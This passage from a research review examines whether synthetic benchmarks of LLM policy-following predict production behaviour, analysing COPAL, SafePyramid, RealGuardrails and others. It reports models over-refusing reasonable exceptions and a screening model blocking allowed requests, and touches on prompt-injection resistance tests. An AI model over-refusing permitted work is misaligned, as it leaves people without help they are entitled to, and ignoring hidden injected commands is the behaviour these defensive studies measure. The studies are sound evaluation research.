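No finite test can guarantee an engine's behaviour, even if the result is perfect. In a second test, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues used 150 cases built from EU and Austrian law, of which 70 called for review or denial. The engine wrongly approved none of the 70. An engine that wrongly approves 4% of such cases would still make no mistakes on 70 of them about 6% of the time (0.96 to the 70th power). The result therefore doesn't rule out a wrong-approval rate of a few per cent, even for a company whose cases closely resemble those in the test.

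COMPASS has the fewest entries in the table. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that invented organisations limit "ecological realism", but they don't connect this to the percentages, the part of the paper readers are most likely to repeat.

### Whether the headlines keep to the limits

The abstract of COMPASS claims more than the paper's results support. Choi and colleagues write there that models refused only 13–40% of "adversarial" violations, and their conclusion gives error rates of 60–87% "under adversarial conditions". Both figures come from the plainly forbidden requests. On the adversarial requests, which disguise the violation, error rates were 80–97%. The mistake understates how often models failed on adversarial requests and hides how badly they did on ordinary forbidden ones. The claim of over 95% accuracy on allowed requests is also too broad. All seven models reached that level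 on plainly allowed requests, but only GPT-5 did so on requests worded to look forbidden, which make up 85% of the allowed set.

The paper also overstates the results of one proposed remedy, a small model that screened requests before they reached the chatbot. It claims that screening raised accuracy above 96% on both kinds of forbidden request, but its data show about 97% on the plain ones and only 54–61% on the disguised ones. The screening model also blocked nearly two-thirds of the allowed requests that looked forbidden.

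Tallam's claims stay closer to the stated limits. In the abstract, Tallam calls the results from real models preliminary and dependent on the scenario. The headline finding, that "silent filtering" is unsafe, comes from a scripted program that always answers from the visible documents and never mentions a gap. The program fails 100% of incomplete tasks by design, so this result can't show how often deployed assistants behave that way. Tallam also describes Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as keeping the same broad order in all three scenarios, but Haiku scored slightly higher than Sonnet on both answers and gap reports in the compliance-audit tasks. Tallam's later warning against assuming a stable order is the safer reading.

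In the GovernBench abstract, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report 98.9% accuracy and limit their claim of no wrong approvals to "the evaluated cases". They also note that the engine was conservative on the legal cases, but they give its accuracy on those cases, 80%, only in the body of the paper.

Wang's abstract is the most careful of the four. Wang reports the most striking result, an improvement of 100 percentage points in recovery, for the faults that the features were meant to address, and notes that effect sizes vary by model. The paper itself is less careful in one place, where Wang calls the tests with language models "ecological validation". That phrase normally implies a natural setting, but these tests used the same constructed tasks and faults as the earlier tests and only replaced the scripted controller with language models.

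### Isolating a cause and estimating the error

Wang's study is also the best argument for artificial tests. The agent sees the same timeout whether or not the payment went through. If no action is safe in both cases, a more capable model can guess better but can't guarantee the right choice. Production logs would rarely isolate this problem, because lost confirmations may coincide with heavy traffic, long sessions or a new software release, any of which could also cause errors. Wang changes only the interface and can therefore attribute the difference in results to it.

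The same approach would work for policies. A researcher could add or remove a single exception in a prompt and keep everything else the same. In a long production prompt with repeated and contradictory rules, an operator who sees a wrong refund may never find out which sentence caused it. A synthetic test can show whether a model has trouble with a particular kind of clause, which would tell the operator what to look for.

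An operator can turn such a result into a forecast only if it knows how often the tested situation occurs in its own system. Suppose Wang's reduction of 56.9 percentage points held at two companies. If one in every 1,000 payments at the first company loses its confirmation after going through, the better interface would prevent about 0.57 duplicate payments per 1,000. If this happens to one in 100,000 payments at the second, the interface would prevent about 0.006 per 1,000, so only the first company may find it worth paying for.

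The general disclaimer that real deployments are messier applies to every synthetic benchmark and gives neither the direction nor the size of the likely error. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* is more informative because it gives a direction. All models in that test were told to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the number of violations. An operator with a more cautious prompt can therefore expect fewer violations, but can't tell how many fewer.

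Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.9% on GovernBench, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.8% to 99.0%. The interval is narrow because it reflects only the variation between batches of cases from one generator, so it doesn't show how accuracy would change on other kinds of cases. On the legal cases, the engine's accuracy was 80%, almost 19 points lower, and all 30 errors were unnecessary referrals to a human. That difference gives an operator of this engine some idea of the size and direction of the error, but it can't be used to correct the score of a prompted language model. The only such model in the study, Gemma 4 31B, scored 97.3% on the same legal cases, and the team didn't run it on the generated ones.

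## Studies that compare authored tests with real deployments

To measure transfer directly, a researcher would run the same models on a synthetic benchmark and under an operator's real prompt with real users, then compare error rates, rankings and kinds of error. No public study of policy-following seems to have done all of this, though several have done part of it.

Companies with enough traffic can also test a model on real conversations. OpenAI takes recent conversations from its products, removes the old model's reply and has a candidate model write a new one. It uses the new replies to estimate how often the candidate will misbehave after release, and can later check the estimates against real traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain that this method uses real conversations because prompts written for a test can be narrow,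 unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. But an operator that hasn't launched its product has no conversations to replay, and a replay doesn't show whether an authored benchmark would have given the same estimate.

Outside researchers can run the same test on a model through its programming interface (API) and through the chatbot that the public uses. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) did this with nine benchmarks on versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For a model that scores 90% through the API, a gap of that size would mean about a third more errors in the chatbot. The benchmarks cover general ability, social bias and sycophancy, so the figure doesn't apply to policy-following, but the study does show that a score can change between the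 API and the finished product even when the questions stay the same.

### Composed requests in COPAL

Liu and colleagues come closest to the comparison an operator needs, because they report results from both an authored benchmark, COPAL, and real exchanges at a company. COPAL mainly covers composed requests.

To build each request, Gemini 3 Flash first splits a fictional company's policies into clauses and records when each applies, which part of the reply it governs and what it requires. It then looks for clauses that could plausibly apply to the same request and that interact in one of four ways. One clause may permit part of an answer while another forbids the rest. One may require a step, such as an identity check, before the assistant does what another allows. Two clauses may treat different fields of the same record differently, or one may send the customer to a member of staff when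 the assistant would otherwise carry on. GPT-5.5 then writes the request. In one example, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, and the assistant may describe the products but may not give personal medical advice.

A reply counts as an error if it omits anything on the request's list of required content or includes anything on its list of forbidden content. Refusing the whole request therefore counts as an error if part of it was allowed.

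Nine models each answered 900 composed requests, with an average error rate of 33.1%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, 15.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest, 49.3%. GPT-5.5 had also written the requests, which may have affected its score. Seven of the nine models did worst when they had to complete a step first. In one failure, the model opened a traveller's itinerary and triggered a notification before verifying who was asking.

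For five of the models, Liu and colleagues also split each composed request into requests that involved one policy each. The error rate was 2.98% on these and 31.11% on the composed originals. Some increase is inevitable, because a composed request gives a model more chances to fail. With an average of 2.6 clauses per request and an independent 2.98% chance of error on each, models would fail on about 7.5% of composed requests. The measured rate is about four times that. Neither length nor the number of clauses explains the difference. The shortest and longest quarters of the composed requests had nearly the same error rate, and models failed on only 1.33% of requests with several clauses that didn't interact.

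But the gap is also partly due to the instructions to GPT-5.5, which were to write requests in which each policy would be easy alone, while the combination "tempts the model to satisfy one policy and miss another". The paired test shows that current models often fail on such requests, but not how common those requests are or how hard an ordinary composed request is.

### Real exchanges at Company M

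The real exchanges come from chatbots deployed by a business that Liu and colleagues call Company M. Human annotators read 1,000 exchanges, with identifying details removed, and recorded how many policies applied to each and whether the reply was wrong.

| Policies that applied | Share of exchanges, Company M | Errors, Company M | Errors, COPAL (five models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear policy | 18.3% | 2.2% | Not tested |
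| One | 34.1% | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| Several | 47.6% | 29.0% | 31.1% |
| All exchanges | 100% | 17.4% | Not applicable |

By the traffic-mix formula, Company M's overall error rate is 0.183 × 2.2% + 0.341 × 9.4% + 0.476 × 29.0% = 17.4%. If the company had tested only single-policy requests, measured the 9.4% exactly, and assumed that composed requests were no harder, it would have forecast 0.183 × 2.2% + 0.817 × 9.4% = 8.1%, or 810 errors in every 10,000 exchanges instead of 1,740.

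At Company M, 79% of the errors came from exchanges that involved several policies. This is good evidence that a benchmark without requests of this kind can miss most of an operator's errors. The share of such exchanges will differ at other operators, and a narrow internal assistant may have very few.

COPAL's error rate on composed requests, 31.1%, is close to Company M's 29.0%, but this doesn't prove that COPAL predicts production, because Company M's chatbots erred about three times as often as COPAL's models on the single-policy requests in the same table. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap, since the 95% interval around the 9.4% runs from roughly 6% to 13%. Putting COPAL's two rates into the formula with Company M's traffic shares, and keeping Company M's own rate for exchanges with no clear policy, gives an overall rate of 16.2%. This is close to the real 17.4% only because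 a slight overestimate for composed requests partly offsets a large underestimate for single-policy requests.

The two sets of results also come from different systems. Liu and colleagues don't say which models or prompts Company M used, or how they chose the 1,000 exchanges. COPAL's composed rates range from 16% to 49% depending on the model, so any production rate in that range would have matched some model in the study. To test whether COPAL results transfer to production, they would have had to run Company M's own model on COPAL. They don't claim that the results transfer, and use the audit only to argue that composed requests deserve a benchmark.

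The audit also cannot test the other two kinds of prediction. It gives no error rates for competing models, so there is no ranking to compare. The annotators marked whether a reply was wrong but not how, so it is unclear whether Company M's chatbots also tended to skip required steps.

### Errors that the judge missed

The two composed rates look less alike after accounting for how the replies were scored. Humans labelled the replies at Company M, while Gemini 3 Flash judged those in COPAL. To check the judge, Liu and colleagues had humans label 200 COPAL replies. The judge missed 35 of the 115 errors the humans found (30.4%) and marked four of the 85 correct replies as errors (4.7%).

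These figures allow a rough correction. If the true error rate is x, the judge will report 0.696x + 0.047(1 − x). Setting this equal to the reported 33.1% gives a true rate of about 44%. The correction could be off by several points, because the audited replies may have been harder than average; humans found errors in more than half of them. But it agrees fairly well with a second check, in which the majority verdict of five judge models on the same 300 requests gave an error rate of 42.6%. If the correction is right, the error rate for COPAL is more than 40%, compared with a human-labelled rate of 29% at Company M.

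The same correction can't make the single-policy rates match. Even if the judge also missed 30% of errors there and raised no false alarms, COPAL's rate would rise only from 3% to about 4.3%, less than half of Company M's.

The choice of judge changed COPAL's error rates far more than its rankings of models. On the 300 requests, the average error rate across the nine models was 32.6% with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and 69.7% with GPT-5.5. The Spearman correlation between Gemini 3 Flash's ranking and each other judge's ranking was at least 0.87. An operator can therefore trust COPAL's rankings more than its error rates, at least for COPAL's own requests.

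### How the wording of requests sets the rate

Liu and colleagues also tested how much their method of writing requests mattered. They used four methods to produce requests for the same 30 companies, kept 12 requests per company from each method, and gave them to the same two models.

| What the request writer received | Errors |
|---|---|
| The policies as written | 4.03% |
| The policies split into clauses | 7.50% |
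| Selected combinations of clauses | 10.69% |
| Selected combinations and a type of failure to aim for | 31.94% |

The error rate rose eightfold with no change in the companies, policies or models. Most of the increase came in the last step, when the writer received a target, such as a reply that releases information before the required check. All four sets of requests had passed the same screening, so the easier ones weren't defective. In a separate check of 240 requests drawn equally from the four methods, 231 were judged both natural and useful for finding errors.

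Liu and colleagues describe the higher rate as "diagnostic yield", meaning more failures found for the same number of tests. This helps an operator find faults before launch. But tests of the same policies could have produced any failure rate between 4% and 32%, and the method does not show which would best predict the failure rate on customers' messages.

Company M's chatbots made about three times as many errors on single-policy requests as COPAL's models did, so the company's 29.0% does not settle the matter in favour of the hardest set. If the chatbots are three times as error-prone on all requests, COPAL's models would have an error rate of about 9% on composed requests like Company M's, which is closer to the 10.69% in the third row. This is only a guess, because the higher single-policy rate might instead come from harder requests or stricter annotators. The audit can therefore support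 quite different views of how realistic COPAL is.

### Three city chatbots

COPAL's method also works on live systems. Liu and colleagues used public material on the chatbots of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook to generate 30 composed requests for each, then sent them to the chatbots. The judge marked 44 of the 90 replies (48.9%) as wrong. The chatbots' error rates were 43%, 50% and 53%, too close to rank them on 30 requests each.

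Liu and colleagues tested real systems but designed the requests to cause failures, so the result isn't an error rate for natural traffic. Each chatbot may also have had private instructions that differed from the public material. If so, a reply could follow the city's own prompt and still count as an error. The 48.9% also can't be compared with a production rate, because nobody measured how often the same three chatbots gave residents wrong answers.

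### Patterns that COPAL leaves out

COPAL's four patterns came from a preliminary study of 300 generated companies. The patterns covered 95.1% of the 2,464 combinations of clauses that the researchers sorted. The researchers excluded the other 121 as too rare or inconsistent, including combinations that depend on who has authority to decide and those in which one clause is an exception to another. Some such clauses may still affect COPAL's requests as conditions on when a rule applies, but COPAL doesn't report separate results for them.

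The 4.9% includes other excluded labels besides authority and exceptions, and it describes policies that a model wrote for imaginary companies, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many of its own rule combinations involve authority or exceptions. The retained patterns each make up between 23% and 24% of the total, a more even split than one would expect from real businesses' policies. A bank with spending limits for each grade of staff, or a clinic with emergency exceptions to its privacy rules, could easily have a much higher share of these combinations, and a model's COPAL score would be little evidence of how it handles them.

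### Natural and manufactured document conflicts

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun et al., 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by putting natural and synthetic cases in the same benchmark. It covers assistants that search a company's documents and pass the results to a model along with the user's question. The 491 questions come from the operational logs of Chinese organisations. The instructions are synthetic and contain an average of 8.4 constraints, covering format, the assistant's role and the handling of evidence. The pipeline removes contradictions between constraints, although such contradictions are common in long production prompts.

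Some constraints specify what the assistant should do if two documents disagree. Such conflicts were rare in the logs, and only 27 of the benchmark's 309 occurred naturally. For the other 282, a language model wrote new passages that contradicted facts in the correct documents. Miao and colleagues compared the average results of 13 models on the two groups.

| Measure | Natural conflicts | Synthetic conflicts |
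|---|---|---|
| Replies that recognised the conflict | 36.0% | 32.2% |
| Replies that met every constraint | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Individual constraints met | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| Claims supported by the documents | 82.7% | 68.4% |

They conclude that the synthetic conflicts are statistically equivalent to the natural ones on the first two measures, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within a margin of 20 percentage points in either direction. That margin is far too wide for most operators. Even if no model had met every constraint on any synthetic conflict, the difference from the natural rate would have been 16 points, still within the margin. On recognising conflicts, the best and worst of the 13 models are only 26 points apart, so a 20-point error could move a model most of the way from one end of the ranking to the other.

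The sample is also small. A model that recognises 36% of 27 conflicts has recognised about ten, and the 95% interval around its rate runs from about 18% to 54%. Averaging over 13 models doesn't solve this, because all 13 faced the same 27 conflicts. If those happened to be unusually obvious, every model would score too high. Measuring a rate of this size to within five percentage points would take about 350 natural conflicts. Miao and colleagues list the small sample as a limitation but still claim the comparison confirms that their synthetic data is realistic.

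The observed differences between the synthetic and natural cases are small on the first two measures, so there is no sign that the synthetic conflicts are much easier or harder to handle. On the last measure, documents failed to support 31.6% of the models' claims in the synthetic cases, compared with 17.3% in the natural ones. An operator who used the synthetic cases to estimate how often its assistant makes unsupported claims would therefore have arrived at nearly twice the rate found in the natural cases. Even when the models, question sources and scoring method are the same, whether synthetic results carry over to natural cases can depend on which measure the operator needs.

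### Edited real prompts and simpler tests

Researchers can also start from real system prompts and write the user messages themselves. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for RealGuardrails, using 14 prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, where users publish their own assistants. They edited the prompts for clarity and added a rule to stay on task. One assistant writes sales emails and should decline anything else. In a test message, a user who can't cancel a television subscription asks it to write a "cold email" to Apple's chief executive.

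The benchmark has 239 handwritten cases, about half of which add a list of banned words to one of the prompts. Another 504 cases include many examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to distract the model. Mu and colleagues ran the same models on three simpler tests. System-IFEval moves IFEval's format rules into the system prompt. System-Rules uses children's games and simple security tasks, and in TensorTrust the model guards an access code. The scores are pass rates in per cent. All the models are old now, but the agreement between tests is still informative.

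| Model | Handwritten | Distractors | System-IFEval | System-Rules | TensorTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.7 | 64.5 | 86.6 | 67.0 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 54.6 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.4 | 48.2 | 77.0 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 59.0 | 64.9 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 73.8 | 47.1 | 49.3 |
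| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 56.6 | 56.4 |

Mu and colleagues don't report correlations between the tests, but these scores are enough to calculate them. Spearman's correlation with the handwritten cases is 0.86 for both System-IFEval and System-Rules, and 0.71 for TensorTrust. The simpler tests gave a fairly good idea of which models would do well on the edited real prompts. They were much less useful for choosing between models in the middle of the ranking. GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 25 points on System-Rules, but the two were level on the handwritten cases.

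The correlation between the handwritten cases and the distractors is only 0.25, even though both use the same 14 prompts. Much of the discrepancy is due to DeepSeek R1, which came last on one and second on the other. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.66, which is still below the figures for the simpler tests. With so few models, none of these correlations is precise. Still, an operator who tests models on a real prompt but invents the wrong kind of user message could get a worse ranking than one who relies on a simple benchmark.

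RealGuardrails is closer to production, but it doesn't measure production behaviour. The editing may have removed the unclear passages that cause trouble in live prompts, and the messages come from researchers. The prompts come from public galleries of user-made assistants rather than from the banks, shops or clinics an operator might want to compare itself with.

### Training on artificial conflicts

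Mu and colleagues also trained models to follow system prompts better, but the gains varied widely between tests. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate good replies, its score rose by 24 points on System-Rules and 22 on TensorTrust. It rose by only three points on the handwritten cases, and on the distractors it fell from 61.9% to 29.2%. Training the model instead to prefer good replies over bad ones raised the handwritten score by 25 points and lowered the TensorTrust score by nine. Combining the two methods improved all five scores. Someone who had seen only the System-Rules and TensorTrust results from the first method would have expected the model to do much better on the other tests than it did.

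The same caution applies to a more recent study, *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, in which Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on pairs of instructions that can't both be followed. In one pair, the system prompt's instruction is to put the user's message inside a set of tags, and the user's instruction is to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct reply is the user's message inside the tags. The researchers combined 99 simple instructions in this way and dropped pairs with empty or identical answers, which left 9,544 examples. A program supplied the correct and incorrect reply for each.

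The team then tested the models on four benchmarks, whose tasks included following rules, protecting secrets and ignoring commands hidden in tool results. They divided each model's performance when instructions conflicted by its performance on similar tasks without a conflict. This ratio rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. The increase doesn't seem to come mainly from the models getting worse at the tasks without conflicts, which would also raise the ratio. Average performance across eight measures without conflicts changed by less than two points for either model.

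This is fairly strong evidence that a skill learned on one artificial task can carry over to others that look quite different, and it makes it more plausible that policy benchmarks measure a general tendency to put the operator's instructions first. Chen and colleagues go further and describe the gains as improvements on "real-world tasks", but researchers wrote all four benchmarks, and the team didn't test the models under a production prompt or on real users' requests. They also acknowledge that the training examples don't reflect typical use.

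The trained skill may not address an operator's most common problem either. In the training examples, a user's instruction conflicts with the system prompt, whereas COPAL's interactions are between two of the operator's own policies. In the Company M audit, 138 of the 174 errors occurred in exchanges involving several policies. A model could learn to ignore every user who contradicts the hotel's prompt and still give out a guest's booking details before the required identity check.

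## Exceptions to rules

An exception is a clause that suspends or changes another rule under stated conditions. COPAL reports no separate results for exceptions, but several other studies test them.

To apply a rule that has no exceptions, a model has to find the rule and compare it with the facts. If the rule has an exception, the model must also find the clause that qualifies it, check whether that clause's condition holds, and check whether a further exception restores the rule. In a long prompt, these clauses may be thousands of words apart.

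Suppose the fictional hotel chain takes payment in advance and has a refund policy with three levels. A guest who cancels less than 48 hours before check-in gets no refund. If an airline has cancelled the guest's flight, the hotel refunds the booking anyway. But this exception doesn't cover promotional rates. The last two columns show the outcomes for two faulty models, one that applies only the base rule and one that misses only the promotional-rate clause.

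| Late cancellation | Flight cancelled | Promotional rate | Correct outcome | Base rule only | Base rule and first exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Yes | No | Either | No refund | No refund | No refund |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refund | No refund (wrong) | Refund |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No refund | No refund | Refund (wrong) |

The table covers eight combinations of facts, and each faulty model is wrong on one of them. A benchmark with one item per combination would score both models at 87.5%, although one withholds money the hotel owes and the other pays out money the hotel doesn't owe. In the last row, a model that has noticed neither exception still reaches the right answer. A benchmark can detect that the model missed them only if it also includes the same case at an ordinary rate.

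### Independent and dependent rules in SafePyramid

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which rules a chatbot has broken. This is the job of a guardrail, a separate model that checks conversations, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well a chatbot follows its own prompt. The benchmark has 1,000 generated conversations, each with three versions of a policy. Level 0 has about 16 independent rules, half of which the conversation comes close to triggering but doesn't. Level 1 keeps these and adds about 13 exceptions and conditional rules. Level 2 has the same kinds of rules, but written in invented terms that the policy defines.

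An exception can excuse a violation, and a conditional rule can turn acceptable behaviour into one. In one example, a chatbot breaks a rule by advising a user on a named person's social-media posts without saying that this isn't legal advice. An exception waives the rule because the user faces a deadline and pressure from an editor, but it also requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until the project has legal clearance. The chatbot doesn't, so it violates the exception instead of the rule. In the same conversation, a question about location data triggers a conditional rule requiring written consent, which makes the chatbot violate a base rule it would otherwise have satisfied.

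The scores below are the percentage of cases in which a model listed all the broken rules and no others. The fourth column is calculated as explained below the table.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 1 expected from rule count alone | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 38 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 33 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8 | 30.1 | 33 | 10.6 |
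| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 32 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 51.9 | 24.8 | 31 | 10.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 29 | 12.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7 | 20.3 | 28 | 6.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4 | 30.6 | 24 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 20 | 13.1 |
| Hunyuan HY3 | 39.2 | 31.9 | 19 | 11.1 |

The average score falls from 49.5% at level 0 to 28.3% at level 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to exceptions and conditions, but level 1 also requires about 29 correct verdicts per case instead of 16. If each model made mistakes at the same rate per rule at both levels, and mistakes were independent, its level 1 score would be its level 0 score raised to the power 28.7/16.1. These expected scores average 28.8%, almost exactly the actual 28.3%. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult conversations, in which case the extra rules would lower scores by less than this calculation predicts,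 and exceptions would explain part of the drop. Still, the drop alone is weak evidence that exceptions are harder than other rules.

The breakdown of errors is better evidence, because exceptions make up only 19% of the rules at level 1 but are the largest source of errors for most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues also asked some models about one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already assembled. GPT-5.5 then scored 47.8% at level 0 and 51.5% at level 1, so it no longer did worse when rules depended on each other. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model built for checking conversations against a policy, fell only from 46.5% to 42.3%, compared with a fall from 38.6% to 2.0% when it had to read the whole policy. These results suggest that the models can often apply an exception once they have it next to its base rule, but have more trouble finding it and keeping track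 of what it changes.

Exceptions may be harder to apply in production prompts. In SafePyramid, every exception must give the number of the rule it overrides, and the checks exclude vague words such as "reasonable". A hotel's prompt might put an exception in a different section from the rule, without a cross-reference, and make it depend on whether the guest acted reasonably. However, exceptions and conditional rules make up 44% of SafePyramid's level 1 rules, a far larger share than Basmov and colleagues found for conditional instructions in prompts from public code.

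More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 mainly where rules interact. Under more lenient scoring, its highest reasoning setting scored 5.5 points above its low setting at level 1 and 14.5 points above it at level 2, with little gain at level 0. An operator who reduces reasoning to save money could see almost no change on a benchmark of independent rules and still get wrong refunds more often.

Level 2 scores are harder to apply to a customer-facing assistant. GPT-5.5 often listed a conditional rule as broken when it should have listed only the base rule that the condition made stricter. An assistant that refunds a booking doesn't have to name the rule, so some of these errors would not affect customers.

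### Deeper chains of exceptions

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested chains with more levels in *Confidently Wrong*. All three work for Aethis, which develops the rule engine that the paper compares with language models, so they have a commercial interest in finding that the models fail. The engine's perfect score on their 225 scenarios isn't informative, because it runs the same formal rules that serve as the answer key. But the team has published its scenarios and results, and reports several findings that weaken its case.

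Each model received the rules and a list of facts about an applicant or claim, then decided whether the applicant qualified or the policy covered the claim. The final verdict was the majority of three runs. Two sets of scenarios use real UK citizenship requirements, and the other two use an invented law on spacecraft crews and invented wording for construction insurance. The study covered eight models, but not all of them ran on every set. The table gives error rates for the four with the most complete results.

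| Rules and date (2026) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship test, one level, March | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| English requirement, two levels, March | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Spacecraft crews, three levels of exception, March | 0% | 10.3% | 8.8% | 25.0% |
| Spacecraft crews, April | Not retested | 1.5% | 11.8% | Not retested |
| Construction insurance, five levels of exception, March | 3.4% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
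| Construction insurance, April | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | Not tested |

All models except GPT-5.4 made most of their errors on rules with three levels of exceptions. Under the spacecraft law, a crew member needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence in all three runs, apparently because they applied the experience exemption only to people aged 60 or over.

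Depth can't fully explain the errors, since Sonnet 4.6 made fewer on the longer insurance chain than on the spacecraft one. Simpson and colleagues attribute the errors more narrowly to rules where a model must check several conditions separately and then combine them across two or more levels of exception. They wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed, which probably raised the error rates. Simpson, who isn't a lawyer, wrote the insurance answers, and no insurance specialist has checked them.

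Some independent evidence suggests that difficulty rises sharply when an exception has its own exception. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) tested a different task, converting legal provisions into trees of conditions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 on provisions without exceptions, 0.18 on those with one level of exceptions and 0.07 on those with exceptions to exceptions. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on the most deeply nested provisions.

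By April, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had almost stopped making errors on the original scenarios, although their names hadn't changed. Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement, because in March Opus 4.6 had failed the same seven spacecraft scenarios in all ten repeat runs. Simpson and colleagues think the vendors updated the models without announcing it. A difference in their testing software could also explain it, since they had already corrected one result because of a fault in that software and withdrawn another that they couldn't reproduce. They then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios, and each of the four model configurations they tested got between 18 and 20 right. The March error rates are therefore not a sound basis for predicting how current models will handle nested rules.

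### Missed exceptions and wrongly applied ones

In the March tests, every error was a wrongful rejection. Simpson and colleagues then added an instruction to evaluate each exemption independently. Opus 4.6 made four wrongful rejections on the spacecraft scenarios instead of seven, but it also made 20 wrongful approvals, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. GPT-5.4 made only one error with the same instruction.

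In SafePyramid, GPT-5.5's most common mistake with exceptions was applying one when the conversation didn't meet its condition. For example, one exception covered users who asked only about the ethics of balancing religious freedom and child welfare. GPT-5.5 applied it because the user asked one such question, although they had also asked for detailed moderation criteria.

*ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests whether models adapt to professional settings, reports much lower error rates. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, models missed an exception that applied, and in 1.3% they invoked one wrongly. The three studies differ in tasks, models and scoring, so their rates aren't comparable. But they also differ in whether models more often miss exceptions or wrongly invoke them, and in one case adding a single instruction changed which error was more common. The hotel therefore can't tell from such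 a benchmark whether its assistant will mostly refuse refunds the hotel owes or pay refunds it doesn't owe.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Staff also make exceptions that appear in no policy. They may extend a deadline during an outage, offer a goodwill credit to an upset customer, or waive a fee for a week after a billing mistake. No public study seems to have examined how deployed models handle these exceptions or how often they arise in conversations with assistants. A benchmark that takes its answer key from the written policy can't measure how well models handle them, because it counts refusing the exception as correct.

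The closest evidence comes from *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025), which gave the same dilemmas to 303 people and 13 models. In one, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. Of the people, 72.7% would process the return, but the models refused most of the time. People also took the size of the breach into account. Most would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, but 90.6% would refuse one 15 miles outside it. The models often refused both. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 of the study's combinations of dilemma and severity, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, did so in 48.

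A model that refuses the torn shirt would pass a benchmark based on the written policy, even though most people would decide differently. The score would understate how many decisions a shop's staff would want to reverse. But the participants weren't shop staff and didn't bear the cost of the refunds, and some companies may prefer an assistant that refuses and passes the case to a person. The dilemmas are also invented, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

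Operators can write these practices into the prompt, but someone first has to find out what they are. Shi and colleagues tested models on building service agents when only a simulated client knew some of the requirements. The models seldom asked the client, and delivered agents that lacked rules a single question would have revealed. An exception can go missing in this way before deployment, though the test isn't evidence of what real staff do.

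Writing the practice down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it either. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a written policy for a service outage, which required the agent to offer a 30-day extension and, if the customer declined, a 50% service credit. The test compared three ways of connecting the agent to its tools, with 30 trials of each. The agent retrieved the policy in every trial but recorded the required credit in only 20, 14 and 20 of the 30 trials, respectively. This is a single scenario, so the rates may not hold for other remedies.

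### Whether flat rules still predict the ranking

A benchmark of flat rules (rules without exceptions) might understate every model's errors on nested rules and still rank the models correctly. The data support the claim that it understates errors. In SafePyramid, every model did worse at level 1 than at level 0, even if the number of rules explains much of the drop. In *Confidently Wrong*, three models made no errors on the two simpler sets, but two of them failed about one in ten spacecraft scenarios.

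Among the strong models in SafePyramid's table, rankings on flat rules (level 0) show almost no correlation with rankings on rules with exceptions (level 1). Spearman's correlation is −0.05. Grok 4.3 drops from fourth to last, while Hunyuan HY3 rises from last to second. Six of the models are within 2.3 points of each other at level 1, so their order is partly chance, but Grok 4.3 is more than ten points below all six. Including the two small guardrail models that were also tested raises the correlation to 0.38, because they ranked last at both levels. Flat rules may therefore separate weak models from strong ones without showing which strong model handles exceptions best. The correlation between levels 1 and 2, which both have exceptions, is 0.66. Ten models are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely, but an operator whose rules have many exceptions would do better to rely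 on a test that includes them.

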